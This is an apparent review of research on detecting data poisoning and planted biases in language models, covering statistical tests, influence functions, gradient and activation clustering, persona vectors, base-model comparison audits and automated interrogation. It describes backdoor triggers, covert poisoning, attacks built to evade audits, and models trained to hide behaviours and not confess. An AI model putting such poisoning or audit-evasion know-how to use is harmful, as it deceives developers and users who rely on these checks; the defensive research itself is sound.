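The test easily flagged the stories that a Llama-3.1-8B teacher wrote under the statement about Muslims, even though none of them mentioned Muslims. The average shift for that statement was 10.76 standard deviations above the mean of the controls. For stories that the ordinary Llama model wrote without the statement, the shift was 1.29 standard deviations above the mean, well below the threshold.

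Cho and colleagues ran the test on stories and code from three models, each biased with four statements. It flagged 15 of the 24 biased datasets and none of the 12 neutral ones. This table gives the $z$-scores for biased stories, the highest score for neutral stories, and the number of biased datasets flagged when code is included:

| Planted statement | Llama | Mistral | OLMo | Highest neutral score | Flagged |
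|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims are dangerous | 10.76 | 7.70 | 7.49 | 1.29 | 6 of 6 |
| Black people are more athletic than intelligent | 6.03 | 3.94 | 6.15 | 2.22 | 5 of 6 |
| Poor people are lazy | 4.67 | 4.48 | 2.58 | 2.36 | 3 of 6 |
| Men are better leaders | 2.34 | 3.37 | 1.21 | 1.74 | 1 of 6 |

A lower threshold would not have helped much. A threshold of 2.4 would have caught two more datasets, but the biased Llama stories about male leadership scored slightly below a neutral dataset, which scored 2.36. Any threshold low enough to catch those stories would also have flagged the neutral dataset.

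### Where the test falls short

The test missed five of the six gender datasets. Cho and colleagues attribute this to weaker biases leaving weaker traces, but their benchmark results don't support that explanation very well. OLMo's stories about male leadership raised its bias score by 22 points and went undetected at $z = 1.21$. Its stories with the racial stereotype raised the score by only 9 points, yet $z$ was 6.15. A low $z$-score is therefore not good evidence that a dataset is harmless.

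The scoring model also has to match the model that wrote the data. When Cho and colleagues used one model family to score another's text, even neutral datasets reached $z$-scores of up to 6.15. A curator would need to know which model wrote the data and have access to its probabilities, which is difficult if that model is closed. If the data has many authors or human authors, it isn't clear what a matching model would be.

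Zero false alarms in 12 tests is encouraging, but the true false positive rate could still be as high as 22%. The neutral data also came from ordinary models, while the biased data came from models that the researchers had first made more willing to write harmful text, so the test might partly be detecting a generally misaligned author. Stories written by such a model without any bias statement would be a useful further control.

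The largest practical weakness is that the curator has to suspect the right bias. The curator could test 200 suspected biases, but at this threshold a clean dataset would produce up to one false alarm on average, and the list could still omit the bias the attacker chose, as a bias benchmark can.

Cho and colleagues also did not test partly poisoned datasets. As a rough estimate, if $z$ rises in proportion to the poisoned share, then for Llama's stories it would go from 1.29 with no poison to 10.76 with every example poisoned, and would pass 3 when about 18% of the examples were poisoned. At a poison rate of 1%, $z$ would be about 1.4, and the dataset would look clean. Curators who know who supplied each example could reduce this problem by testing each supplier's contribution separately.

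### Recovering the bias without a suspicion

Hu, Koyejo and Potts show that if a model wrote a dataset under some hidden instruction, then in theory no other instruction makes the data as probable. The curator can therefore search for the instruction that makes the data most probable and read it, without having to guess beforehand what the poison might be.

SALVE first trains a soft prompt, a set of 128 vectors that takes the place of a written instruction, to make the dataset as probable as possible. It then has the model put this prompt into words. The result is often generic, so SALVE builds the text sentence by sentence and keeps the versions that best predict the data.

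Hu, Koyejo and Potts tested this on number lists from versions of Qwen2.5-7B that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The recovered instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. LARGO, a related method, succeeded in 17, and seven other prompt-optimisation techniques never did. SALVE found the animal even in datasets that had failed to change the student, so it can warn a curator about data that might take effect only under a different training method. It also worked on examples that the researchers had selected from real preference data (pairs of answers marked better and worse) to covertly encourage sycophancy or misalignment.

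This method is the most attractive for a curator because its output is a sentence that a person can judge. But the number lists were an easy case in one respect, because one model wrote all 10,000 under a single instruction. Real instruction datasets mix many authors and purposes, so the instruction that best explains the whole dataset might describe its general style and miss a bias present in only a small part of the data.

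## Can the training process show which examples plant the bias?

A fine-tuner can measure an example's effect on the model as well as inspect its wording. These measurements detect poisoned examples well when the examples share a fixed trigger and a fixed response and make up several percent of the data. There is much less evidence that they work on rare poison or on biases without a trigger word. Many of the methods also need a sample of the bias to start from.

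### Influence functions

An example acts on a model through its gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss on that example rises as the weight increases. Training moves the weights the opposite way. An influence function uses gradients to estimate how the model would behave if one example had counted for slightly more or less, without retraining it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, define the influence of a training example $z_k$ on a test response $z_{\text{test}}$ as

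$$\mathcal{I}(z_{\text{test}}, z_k) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_k)$$

The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A negative influence means that giving the example more weight makes the test response more probable.

Take a model with only two weights and

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

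where the test response is a recipe that recommends Haldens biscuits. Three training examples might then compare as follows:

| Training example | Gradient | Dot product with the test gradient | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recipe | (4, 0) | 4 | −0.5 |
| Recipe recommending Haldens | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| Recipe recommending a rival | (2, −1) | 1 | +0.75 |

The plain dot product ranks the ordinary recipe first. But the loss curves steeply in the first direction, which means the rest of the data largely determines the first weight and one more example hardly moves it. Dividing by the curvature corrects for this and ranks the Haldens recipe first. Any one example still has a tiny effect. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, removing the Haldens recipe would raise the loss on the test response by about 2/1,000.

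For a model with 7 billion parameters, $H$ would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so nobody computes it exactly. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Fine-tuning usually hasn't, and $H$ may then have no usable inverse. Researchers therefore approximate $H$ and add a small constant to its diagonal, which is called damping. EK-FAC, the approximation that Anthropic used on models with up to 52 billion parameters, treats each layer separately and builds its part of $H$ from much smaller matrices. The approximation that needs the least computation drops $H$ and uses the dot product of the gradients.

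### Influence functions against a trigger attack

In *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (2025), Jiawei Li repeated Wan and colleagues' James Bond attack on T5-small, which has fewer than 100 million parameters. Li's idea was to reverse the meaning of the test queries and see how each training example's influence changes. An ordinary positive review that makes "positive" a more likely answer to a query should make that answer less likely once the query's meaning is reversed. A poisoned example ties "positive" to a name, so its influence should stay much the same.

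The first version, which reversed the queries in only one way, flagged 653 examples, of which 23 (3.5%) were poisoned. That is not much better than the 2% expected from picking at random. Li also chose the 100 test queries with the most trigger words, which a defender could not do without knowing the trigger.

The second version combined six ways of changing the queries, such as negation, antonyms and paraphrase. Li tested it on 1,000 film-review sentences, about 33 of them poisoned. One rule flagged examples whose influence varied most across the six changes. It caught every poisoned example with 66% precision, or about 17 false alarms. Another rule flagged only examples identified by several types of change, and it caught 91% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms.

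These rates are far better than those of text filters, but the test is small and somewhat puzzling. The first version relies on a poisoned example's influence staying the same when the query changes, while the variance rule relies on it varying unusually widely. The attack also barely worked on T5-small. Across 32 test tasks, the share of positive predictions was 62.1% after clean training and 64.4% after poisoned training, so the defence had little damage to undo. Zero false alarms among about 967 clean examples is also compatible with a false positive rate of up to 0.3%, which would mean about 160 false alarms in a dataset of 52,000.

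In a second experiment, Li poisoned 1% of GSM8K's training problems so that a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model would answer "James Bond always wins" whenever the name appeared. The queries this time were the first 100 test problems, so choosing them required no knowledge of the trigger. Six of the 10 highest-ranked examples and 15 of the top 100 were poisoned. After Li removed those 100 and retrained, the model no longer produced the phrase.

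That last result is surprising. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so roughly 60 of the 75 poisoned ones remained, and in the experiments by Souly and colleagues 60 would have been plenty. Perhaps the 15 removed examples mattered most, or perhaps the second training run happened to learn the trigger less well. Removing 15 poisoned examples at random and retraining would help distinguish between these explanations.

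On TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, Li could run only a simple threshold. When 5% of the examples were poisoned, the threshold caught all of them, but its precision was 5.9%, which implies that it flagged about 85% of the dataset.

### Comparing activations instead

Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions mostly fail on larger models, and that a simpler method, representation similarity, does better. It compares the model's internal activations on a test response with its activations on each training example, and ranks the closest examples first. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on backdoored data, then tried to trace a triggered response to training examples with the same trigger. With one trigger in the data, the influence methods ranked a correct example first 72 to 82% of the time. With five different triggers, this fell to between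 16 and 43%, while representation similarity stayed at 96% or above.

The gap was wider when they traced harmful answers in a dataset where about 8% of the examples were harmful. Influence methods ranked a harmful example first at most 21% of the time, and at most 7% on Llama-2, while representation similarity did so at least 96% of the time. But a defender has to remove nearly all of the poison. When the researchers took the examples that similarity ranked highest, as many as there were harmful ones in the data, they found 51% of the harmful examples for Llama-2 and only 16% for Mistral.

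Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute the negative results to errors in approximating $H^{-1}$, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the fact that a change in the weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), which uses influence functions to find toxic training examples, cites work that instead found influence more effective than similarity. *IF-GUIDE* relies on EK-FAC, whereas the negative results come from approximations that need less compute, so approximation error may explain much of the disagreement, although the mismatch between weights and behaviour would affect any approximation.

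### A few flagged words in a long response

Both kinds of method work less well when only a small part of a response carries the bias. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for jailbreak data, which trains a model to comply with harmful requests. Most tokens in a harmful answer are ordinary words, and their gradients outweigh those of the few tokens that make it harmful. The same must hold for a planted brand name in a 500-word story. In PoisonForge, a single mention had less effect in longer responses, which suggests that diluting the bias also weakens the attack.

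One method scores each training example by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the gradient of a small set of known bad examples. In the jailbreak test, the researchers hid 97 harmful examples among about 41,800. This rate, 0.23%, is closer to a realistic attack than the rates in most tests of this kind. To get a reliable comparison set, they had Llama-Guard flag fewer than 200 candidates and then checked these by hand. For gender bias, where the outputs were short, they used the model's biased answers directly.

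The method beat the best competing detectors by up to 7.5% on jailbreak data and by 44.1% on gender bias. These gains are in the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a detector's precision over all possible thresholds. The larger gain on gender bias is unsurprising, because most of those competitors are classifiers built to recognise harmful content.

A later version, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (ICML 2026), reduces how much the ordinary words contribute to the representations of the training examples and the targets before comparing them. It works with hidden states as well as gradients, and again reports better results than classifiers on jailbreaks and gender bias. This looks like the right direction for planted biases, though the defender still has to supply the bad examples.

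### Looking for a group that stands out

Two methods from 2018 need no bad examples. Both rest on the idea that poisoned examples have something in common inside the model. Activation clustering, from Chen and colleagues, sorts the examples' activation vectors into clusters and treats a small, separate cluster as suspect. Spectral signatures, from Tran, Li and Mądry, look for a direction. If $h_i$ is the activation vector of example $i$ and $\bar h$ is the average over the dataset, the steps are:

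1. Subtract $\bar h$ from every $h_i$ and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
2. Find the matrix's top right singular vector $v$, the direction in which the examples vary most.
3. Give each example the score $s_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$.
4. Flag the examples with the highest scores.

This works only if the poison is what makes the examples vary most. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poison rate and $D$ the distance between the average poisoned vector and the average clean one. The poison then adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$ along the line between the two averages. If clean examples vary little along that line, and their standard deviation in their own most varied direction is $\sigma$, then $v$ points towards the poison roughly when

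$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,D^2 > \sigma^2$$

At a poison rate of 10%, $D$ has to exceed about 3.3 standard deviations. At 1%, the rate in PoisonForge, it has to exceed 10, and at 0.1% it has to exceed 32.

The variety of clean instruction data makes this harder still. The direction of greatest variation in a mixed dataset is more likely to separate code from prose than poison from clean text, and the highest scores would go to some unusual but harmless task. The 2018 spectral method avoids this by examining a classifier's training data one class at a time. A fine-tuner could similarly examine one task at a time, which would also raise the poison rate within the data examined. If ten of 100 poems carry the planted word, the rate among poems is 10%. In PoisonForge, however, there were no clean poems to compare with the poisoned ones.

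Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, tested a modern form of activation clustering called CUBE, which clusters hidden states after training on the suspect data. With Llama-2-7B and a poison rate of 10%, it caught every poisoned example in all 12 combinations of dataset and attack. But its F1 scores, which combine precision and true positive rate, ranged from 25 to 70%. These scores imply that it also discarded between about 10% and 66% of the clean examples. The clean and the poisoned examples had each split into more than one group, so the clusters did not match the division between clean and poisoned data.

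### Clustering gradients

Wu and colleagues got much better results by clustering gradients. Their method, GraCeFul, works without first training on the suspect data. It computes each example's gradient in the model's output layer and applies a discrete cosine transform, the operation JPEG compression uses to separate coarse patterns from fine detail. It keeps the coarsest 1/64 of the result, compresses that to 32 numbers per example, splits the dataset into two clusters and deletes the smaller one. They reason that a backdoor maps many different questions to the same output, which is simpler to learn than answering each question, and that simple patterns show up in the coarse part.

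| Dataset | CUBE: poison caught | CUBE: F1 | GraCeFul: poison caught | GraCeFul: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 40–50% | 87–89% | 93–94% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 36–39% | 100% | 100% |
| NQ | 100% | 25–70% | 98–100% | 99–100% |
| CoQA | 100% | 31–34% | 100% | 100% |

GraCeFul's F1 scores are as high as its true positive rates allow, so it flagged practically no clean examples. The attack success rate fell from between 82 and 99% without a defence to 0% in every combination. The 0% is a lower bound, because an attack counted as successful only if the response matched the expected text exactly. A wrong answer followed by the attacker's link would not have counted.

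This is good evidence that gradient clustering stops a fixed trigger with a fixed payload. Every poisoned response in these tests ended with the same sentence, inviting the user to click a link. A bias towards one politician, expressed in different words each time, gives the gradients much less in common. All four datasets also consist of questions and answers in one format, so little else could have split the examples into two clusters. In a mixed instruction dataset, the smaller cluster might just be the coding examples. Because GraCeFul always deletes a cluster, it would also delete part of a clean dataset.

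Gradients from the last attention layer worked about as well as those from the output layer, but the attacks still succeeded 60 to 99% of the time with gradients from the first layer.

### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, let a fine-tuner check the data for a particular trait, such as sycophancy. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it does not:

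$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{no trait}}$$

To screen an example with prompt $p_i$ and response $r_i$, one can compare that response with the base model's own response $\hat r_i$ to the same prompt:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{\big(h(p_i, r_i) - h(p_i, \hat r_i)\big)\cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

A large $\Delta_i$ means that training on the example would probably push the model towards the trait. If the base model's activations score 2.0 along $v$ on its own answer and 3.5 on the training response, then $\Delta_i$ is 1.5. Subtracting the base model's score matters because some prompts bring out a trait in any model. For example, a request for a villain's speech will produce a high score whether or not the example is poisoned. According to the textbook, the method catches examples that language-model filters miss.

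Persona vectors suit broad traits better than narrow preferences. A developer can easily think of testing for sycophancy or hostility, but would have to suspect a fondness for Haldens before looking for it. The statement test of Cho and colleagues has the same limitation. Some traits are also hard to measure with persona vectors. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure could not extract certain directions from open-weight models, although using the vector from a related fine-tuned version could recover them. It leaves open whether the vectors still work after fine-tuning, which matters more for monitoring a model while it trains than for screening data with the base model.

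### Computing cost

Influence functions take a lot of computation. Jiawei Li needed up to four hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to score 1,000 examples with T5-small. If the time grew in proportion, 52,000 examples would take about 200 hours, and a 7-billion-parameter model would take roughly a hundred times as long. Memory is the tighter limit, and it prevented the full method from running on TinyLlama. Restricting the calculation to a LoRA adapter helps a great deal, so *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), which compares attribution methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, used LoRA throughout.

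Shortcuts reduce the computing time and storage to amounts most fine-tuners could manage. Pan and colleagues compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection, so the gradients of 52,000 examples would fit in less than 2 gigabytes. On a dataset that took 252 minutes to train on, GraCeFul took 40 minutes and CUBE took 114. But GraCeFul needs a lot of storage. For Llama-2-7B, the coarse part of each gradient is about 2 million numbers, so 52,000 examples would take up more than 200 gigabytes before the final compression.

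### When nobody has seen the bias

The main objection to attribution, and a serious one, is that it requires a sample of the bad behaviour, which a defender facing an unknown bias doesn't have. Even a defender with a sample may not need attribution, since a text search is enough to find a brand name. Attribution is more useful for biases with no fixed wording, such as answers that dwell on a politician's failures. It is probably least useful for covert poisoning, where no small set of examples causes the bias.

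Clustering avoids the objection, but so far only for repetitive poison. The GSM8K experiment offers a more interesting way around it, because ordinary test problems were enough to bring six poisoned examples into the top ten. This probably would not work for a bias that appears only in poems, since the defender would learn little about poems from math problems.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal et al., 2026) traces a concept instead of an output, measuring how much each training example moves the model along a direction that represents a trait. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets that make models misaligned, including bad medical advice and insecure code, and used several attribution methods to choose which examples to remove. On all four datasets, Concept Influence changed the model's "evilness", as scored by a judge model, more effectively than the other methods. It doesn't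 require a sample response, but a defender must still suspect a particular trait. The researchers also grouped the training data by the features it activates in the model, and a person could read through these groups without having a particular bias in mind.

A fine-tuner can also find the sample first, by comparing the model before and after training. In *probe based data attribution*, the interpretability company Goodfire did this for a stage of OLMo 2's training on pairs of better and worse answers, and found a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. It then ranked the training data by its contribution to that behaviour, and retrained the model after removing or reversing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs. The same steps would suit planted biases. Pan and colleagues suggest that user complaints could also supply the sample.

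If the fine-tuner knows who supplied each example, a ranking can help trace the poison to its source without being very accurate. In the GSM8K experiment, 85 of the top 100 examples were not poisoned. But if one contributor had supplied all the poisoned examples and nothing else, that contributor would account for 1% of the data and 15 of the top 100 examples, compared with about one expected by chance.

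## Can a finished model be audited through its answers alone?

Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data or watch its training run, but can question the model and study its answers. This works fairly well when the auditor can ask the base model the same questions. In the best test so far, this comparison found most strong biases that attackers had attached to one task, as long as the task was on the auditor's list and the bias relied on recurring words. Asking a model about its own biases is less reliable, especially when a bias appears only under a condition that the questions don't meet.

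### Comparing a model with its base

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun and colleagues start with a list of 141 writing tasks with up to 30 prompts each. The auditor sees only the two models' answers and token probabilities. Stage A narrows the list to three tasks, and Stage B searches the answers to those three for suspicious words.

For each prompt in Stage A, the base model writes a continuation of up to 64 tokens. Both models then read this same text, and at each position the auditor compares the probabilities they give to the next token. Let $p_{\text{ft}}$ and $p_{\text{base}}$ be the two distributions and $m$ their average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is

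$$D_{\text{JS}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w p_{\text{ft}}(w)\log\frac{p_{\text{ft}}(w)}{m(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w p_{\text{base}}(w)\log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(w)}{m(w)}$$

It is 0 if the models agree completely and, with natural logarithms, at most 0.69. If only two words could come next, and the base model gave them 90% and 10% while the fine-tuned model gave them 50% each, the divergence would be about 0.10. The score of a task $r$ with prompts $\mathcal{P}_r$ is the average over the $T_x$ positions in each continuation and over all the prompts:

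$$S_A(r) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}_r|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{P}_r}\frac{1}{T_x}\sum_{t=1}^{T_x} D_{\text{JS}}^{(t)}(x)$$

Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions, so a high score does not show poisoning. In the main test, the poisoned task ranked first for only 12 of 108 models. For the other 96, one of two question-writing tasks ranked first, and both of these also ranked near the top in clean models.

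Stage B therefore looks at what the models write. It samples three responses to each prompt from each model, up to 90 per task, and collects every string of one to six words in the fine-tuned model's responses. It discards any string that occurs in a base-model response. A response counts towards a remaining string $c$ only if $c$ includes a meaningful word that appears neither in the prompt nor in any of the base model's responses to the task. At least three responses must count. The share that counts is the string's coverage, and the task's score is the highest coverage of any string:

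$$S_B(r) = \max_c \frac{\text{responses that count towards } c}{\text{all responses of the fine-tuned model}}$$

The audit flags the model if any of the three tasks scores 0.60 or more (at least 54 of 90 responses). It then reports the highest-scoring task and a list of suspicious strings.

### "Guatemala" and "Birds"

One poisoned model wrote "Guatemala" into 87% of its verses, or about 78 of 90. The base model never used the word in its verses, so coverage was 0.87. Stage B flagged the poisoned model because this was well above 0.60.

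Another model was the stronger attack, mentioning "Birds" in 92% of its verses. But the base model also wrote about birds, so Stage B discarded the word. The best remaining string, "hello", had a coverage of 0.56, or 50 responses, which was four too few to flag the model. Stage B detected one of the three strong attacks that planted "Birds" in verse. An attacker promoting a brand that the base model already mentions often might avoid detection for the same reason.

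Stage B sometimes catches poison by its side effects. One model had learned to name countries in Central America, and "Costa Rica" appeared in 52% of its verses, which is below the threshold. But "shiny" appeared in 74%. That word occurred in three of the ten poisoned training examples and in none of the 1,000 clean ones, so the model had learned it along with the bias. However, "make sure" also appeared in 74% of a clean model's dialogue summaries, so the auditor has to judge which string matters without relying on coverage.

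### How many poisoned models the audit found

Sun and colleagues used LoRA to make 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, following the PoisonForge set-up but with 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples. The target task was writing verse, a turn of dialogue or a long story. The planted content was a fixed word or name, a whole sentence, or a category. They called an attack successful if at least 60% of the responses on the target task contained the planted content.

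| Result | All 108 models | 53 successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stage A puts the target task in the top three | 73 | 49 |
| Stage B flags the target task when told which one it is | 64 | 49 |
| The full audit reports the target task | 56 | 45 |

The full audit named a wrong task for one model and passed the other 51 as clean. When Sun and colleagues repeated the audit on two new sets of responses, it found 55 and 53 models instead of 56. Long stories were the hardest case. Stage B flagged only 5 of the 36 models with that target, but only three of those attacks had succeeded. Doubling the length of the sampled responses raised the number of flagged models from 5 to 11, because more of the stories then reached the planted words.

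The audit flagged one of 30 clean models. With so few models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 17%, and Sun and colleagues adjusted two of Stage B's rules after looking at false alarms on these same models. Among another 48 clean models, the audit flagged one or two, depending on the random sampling. If 10 of 1,000 downloaded models carried a strong bias, the audit would flag eight or nine of them and about 33 clean models at the measured rates. This many false alarms is tolerable because every flag comes with a task and a few words for a person to check, which a score alone would not provide. A person can dismiss a flag for "make sure", for example, in a minute.

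The comparison with the base model is the main safeguard against false alarms. Without it, Stage B would have flagged 107 of the 108 poisoned models, but also 96 of 430 tests on clean models instead of none. Stage A also reduces false alarms and helps identify the poisoned task. When Sun and colleagues skipped it and ran Stage B on all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 poisoned ones.

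Access to the models' internals did not improve the search for the target task. Comparing the two models' token probabilities put the target in the top three for 73 models, while comparing attention outputs did so for 29 and comparing final hidden states for 25. Internal signals did better only when Sun and colleagues could also compare with clean control models, which a downloader does not have. Stage A needed only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, so the audit could also run through a service that reveals only those. Once the base model's outputs are stored, auditing another model takes about 13 minutes on an H100 graphics processor.

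### Other models and other attacks

The audit reported the right task for 61 of 108 poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. It reported a wrong task for another 20, and for 19 of those the audit named the same dialogue-summarisation task that had caused a false alarm on one of the nine clean models. These 19 flags should not count as detections, because the evidence for them came from the models' harmless training data.

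The audit still detected poisoning in models trained with full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues trained 126 models this way. The attack succeeded in 38, and the audit identified the right task for 37 of those. It flagged none of 18 clean models.

They also applied Stage A to the attack by Yan and colleagues, in which a topic or type of request activates the bias. Stage A ranked the right group of requests first among 47 groups for all four poisoned models. In a second test with 14 groups, it did so for six of seven poisoned models and for none of eight pairs of clean models. The comparison can therefore locate conditions other than a task, but it doesn't reveal what the attacker planted. Planted criticism of Joe Biden would be hard to identify with Stage B, because a model can word it differently each time. Planted refusals would probably be easier, because they tend to reuse the same few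 phrases.

Attackers who know how the audit works can weaken it, but in these tests they mostly weakened their own attacks too. Sun and colleagues designed 12 attacks to evade Stage B's rule. The attacks' success rates fell by a median of 56 percentage points, and only two stayed above 60%. Stage B flagged both, along with five of the weaker ones. In an earlier test with three such models, two attacks stayed successful, and one of them escaped detection as the coverage of its most common string fell from 0.92 to 0.42. The attackers in the larger test did not know the final version of the rule, so a better-informed attacker might weaken the audit more.

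Ordinary rewording also reduced detection. The auditor's prompts for the target tasks used the same instructions as the poisoned training examples, which a real auditor would not have. When Sun and colleagues paraphrased those instructions, the number of correct reports fell from 55 to 34. Much of the drop occurred because only 36 attacks still succeeded on the new wording, down from 52. The audit found 42 of the 52 successful attacks with the original wording and 25 of the 36 with the paraphrases.

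### A threshold that equals the definition of success

Some of these results follow from the definitions. An attack counts as successful if the planted content appears in 60% of responses, and Stage B flags a string that appears in 60% of responses. If the planted content includes a word that neither the prompts nor the base model's responses contain, Stage B must flag every successful attack once it tests the right task. This condition held for 35 of the 38 successful attacks with a fixed word or sentence, and Stage B flagged all 35. The more informative findings are that Stage A shortlisted the right task for 49 of 53 successful attacks and that clean models rarely reached the threshold.

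The definition also excludes many biases that a user would want to know about. If a model were hostile in 40% of its answers about a politician, as in one of Yan and colleagues' experiments, the attack would count as a failure. The audit reported the right task for only 11 of the 55 attacks with success rates below 60%.

A lower threshold looks better on this evidence. At 0.50, the audit would have named the right task for 65 Llama models instead of 56 and still flagged only one of the 30 clean models. In the set of 48, the number flagged under at least one of three random seeds would have risen from two to three. Raising the threshold to 0.80 would have cut the correct reports to 30.

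### When the target task stays out of sight

The clean part of the training data in the main test covered only 20 tasks. Sun and colleagues retrained 12 of the poisoned models with the same poison but a wider range of clean data:

| Clean training data | Right task reported, shortlist of 3 | Right task reported, shortlist of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| 40 tasks | 2 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
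| 100 tasks | 1 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Ordinary chat | 8 of 12 | Not tested |

The attacks still worked, and Stage B still flagged every successful one when given the target task. But the model had changed on many of the auditor's tasks for harmless reasons, which pushed the target out of the top three. Lengthening the shortlist to ten fixes this but more than triples the work in Stage B. With only 20 clean tasks, however, the longer shortlist let in a harmless task that Stage B flagged for several models, including a clean one. The auditor usually doesn't know how varied the training data was, so the right length is hard to choose.

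In the chat test, the audit named the right task for all seven successful attacks. This result is more encouraging because many people fine-tune on conversations that do not match any task on the list. But the chat dataset had only 1,000 conversations, and nobody has yet tested the audit on a model trained on 50,000.

A worse problem arises if the target task is missing from the auditor's list. When Sun and colleagues removed that task from the list, 100 of the 108 poisoned models passed as clean. The audit flagged the other eight under the wrong task, but each time it returned the planted content, part of it, or a member of the planted category, because the bias had spread to other tasks. The paper counts these eight results as errors, but they would still be useful to an auditor.

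The audit can also miss a poisoned task that is on its list. Sun and colleagues audited 16 older models that attackers had poisoned on two other listed tasks, summarising scientific abstracts and explaining health claims. Six of the attacks succeeded, but the audit named the right task for only one model. This test was small, and it was harder because each model had only ten poisoned examples, with fewer mentions of the planted content. Still, the results suggest that verse and dialogue are easier to audit than some other tasks.

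### Asking the model about itself

An auditor without the base model can still question the suspect model. The simplest way is to ask it direct questions, such as what it is loyal to. The auditor can also prefill the answer by writing its first words, such as "My loyalty is to", and letting the model continue. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic published in 2025, automates longer questioning. One language model follows short written instructions to question the suspect model over several turns, and another grades the conversations.

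Draganov and colleagues tried all three on models with the covert poison described earlier. One group of models always favoured Ronald Reagan. A second group favoured Catholicism, mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. For the direct questions and prefilled answers, GPT-5 read the responses and decided whether something was off. The Petri rows give the average score, out of 10, for how much the conversations needed attention:

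| Audit | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma-3 | OLMo-2 | Clean Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions, always-on bias | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Direct questions, conditional bias | 20% | 10% | 80% | 0% | 10% |
| Prefilled answers, always-on bias | – | – | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| Prefilled answers, conditional bias | – | – | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Petri, always-on bias | 6.5 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
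| Petri, conditional bias | 6.2 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 6.4 |

Direct questions worked surprisingly well against the always-on bias, given how thoroughly the same poison had escaped the data filters. But an audit can detect that something is wrong without identifying what. GPT-5 recognised that someone had steered the model's opinions in 60% of the audits of Gemma-3, 30% for GPT-4.1 Mini, 10% for GPT-4.1 and none for OLMo-2. It mentioned Reagan in its explanations in 40% of the audits of GPT-4.1, 30% for Gemma-3 and none for the other two.

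The comparison is also fair only for Gemma-3, because the clean control was a Gemma-3 model. The published instructions for the GPT-5 judge name Gemma as the model under audit. If Draganov and colleagues used the same instructions for every model, a GPT model that professed loyalty to OpenAI might have looked suspicious just because the judge had been told it was Gemma. The direct-question rate for the clean model was 30% in one set of audits and 10% in the other, so a difference of 20 percentage points could be noise.

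Direct questions failed to detect the conditional bias in three of the four models. The exception was Gemma-3, which looked suspicious in 80% of the audits, compared with 10% for its control. But none of GPT-5's explanations mentioned Reagan or Catholicism, which is unsurprising because none of the questions mentioned Reagan. An auditor would therefore have had little idea what to look for next.

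The poisoned Gemma-3 models scored 6.8 on Petri and their clean control scored 6.4, so most of the score evidently reflects ordinary behaviour that Petri's grader counts against a model. When Draganov and colleagues instructed Petri to look for favouritism, the gap widened for the always-on Gemma-3 model, to 5.9 against 4.5, but GPT-4.1 scored 4.0, below the clean model.

### Better interrogators

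Petri's standard instructions may partly explain its poor performance. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that these instructions focus on opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, which is very different from a fondness for Reagan. AuditBench consists of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. The models were also trained not to confess.

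The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, which questioned each suspect model and then submitted ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right, which happened 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 30.9% when the auditor could also read Petri's conversations. The extra material distracted the auditor, which questioned the suspect about a third as often and followed up many false leads from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri helped with some behaviours that take several turns to appear. The auditor recognised models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits with Petri's help and in 17 without it.

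Prefilling the start of an answer made no difference when the auditor had to write the opening itself, because it often chose openings the suspect model would have written anyway. The success rate rose to 51.6% when a second model wrote a varied batch of prompts and openings. The best tool, with a success rate of 58.0%, gave the suspect model a similar batch of plain texts to continue, without the usual chat format.

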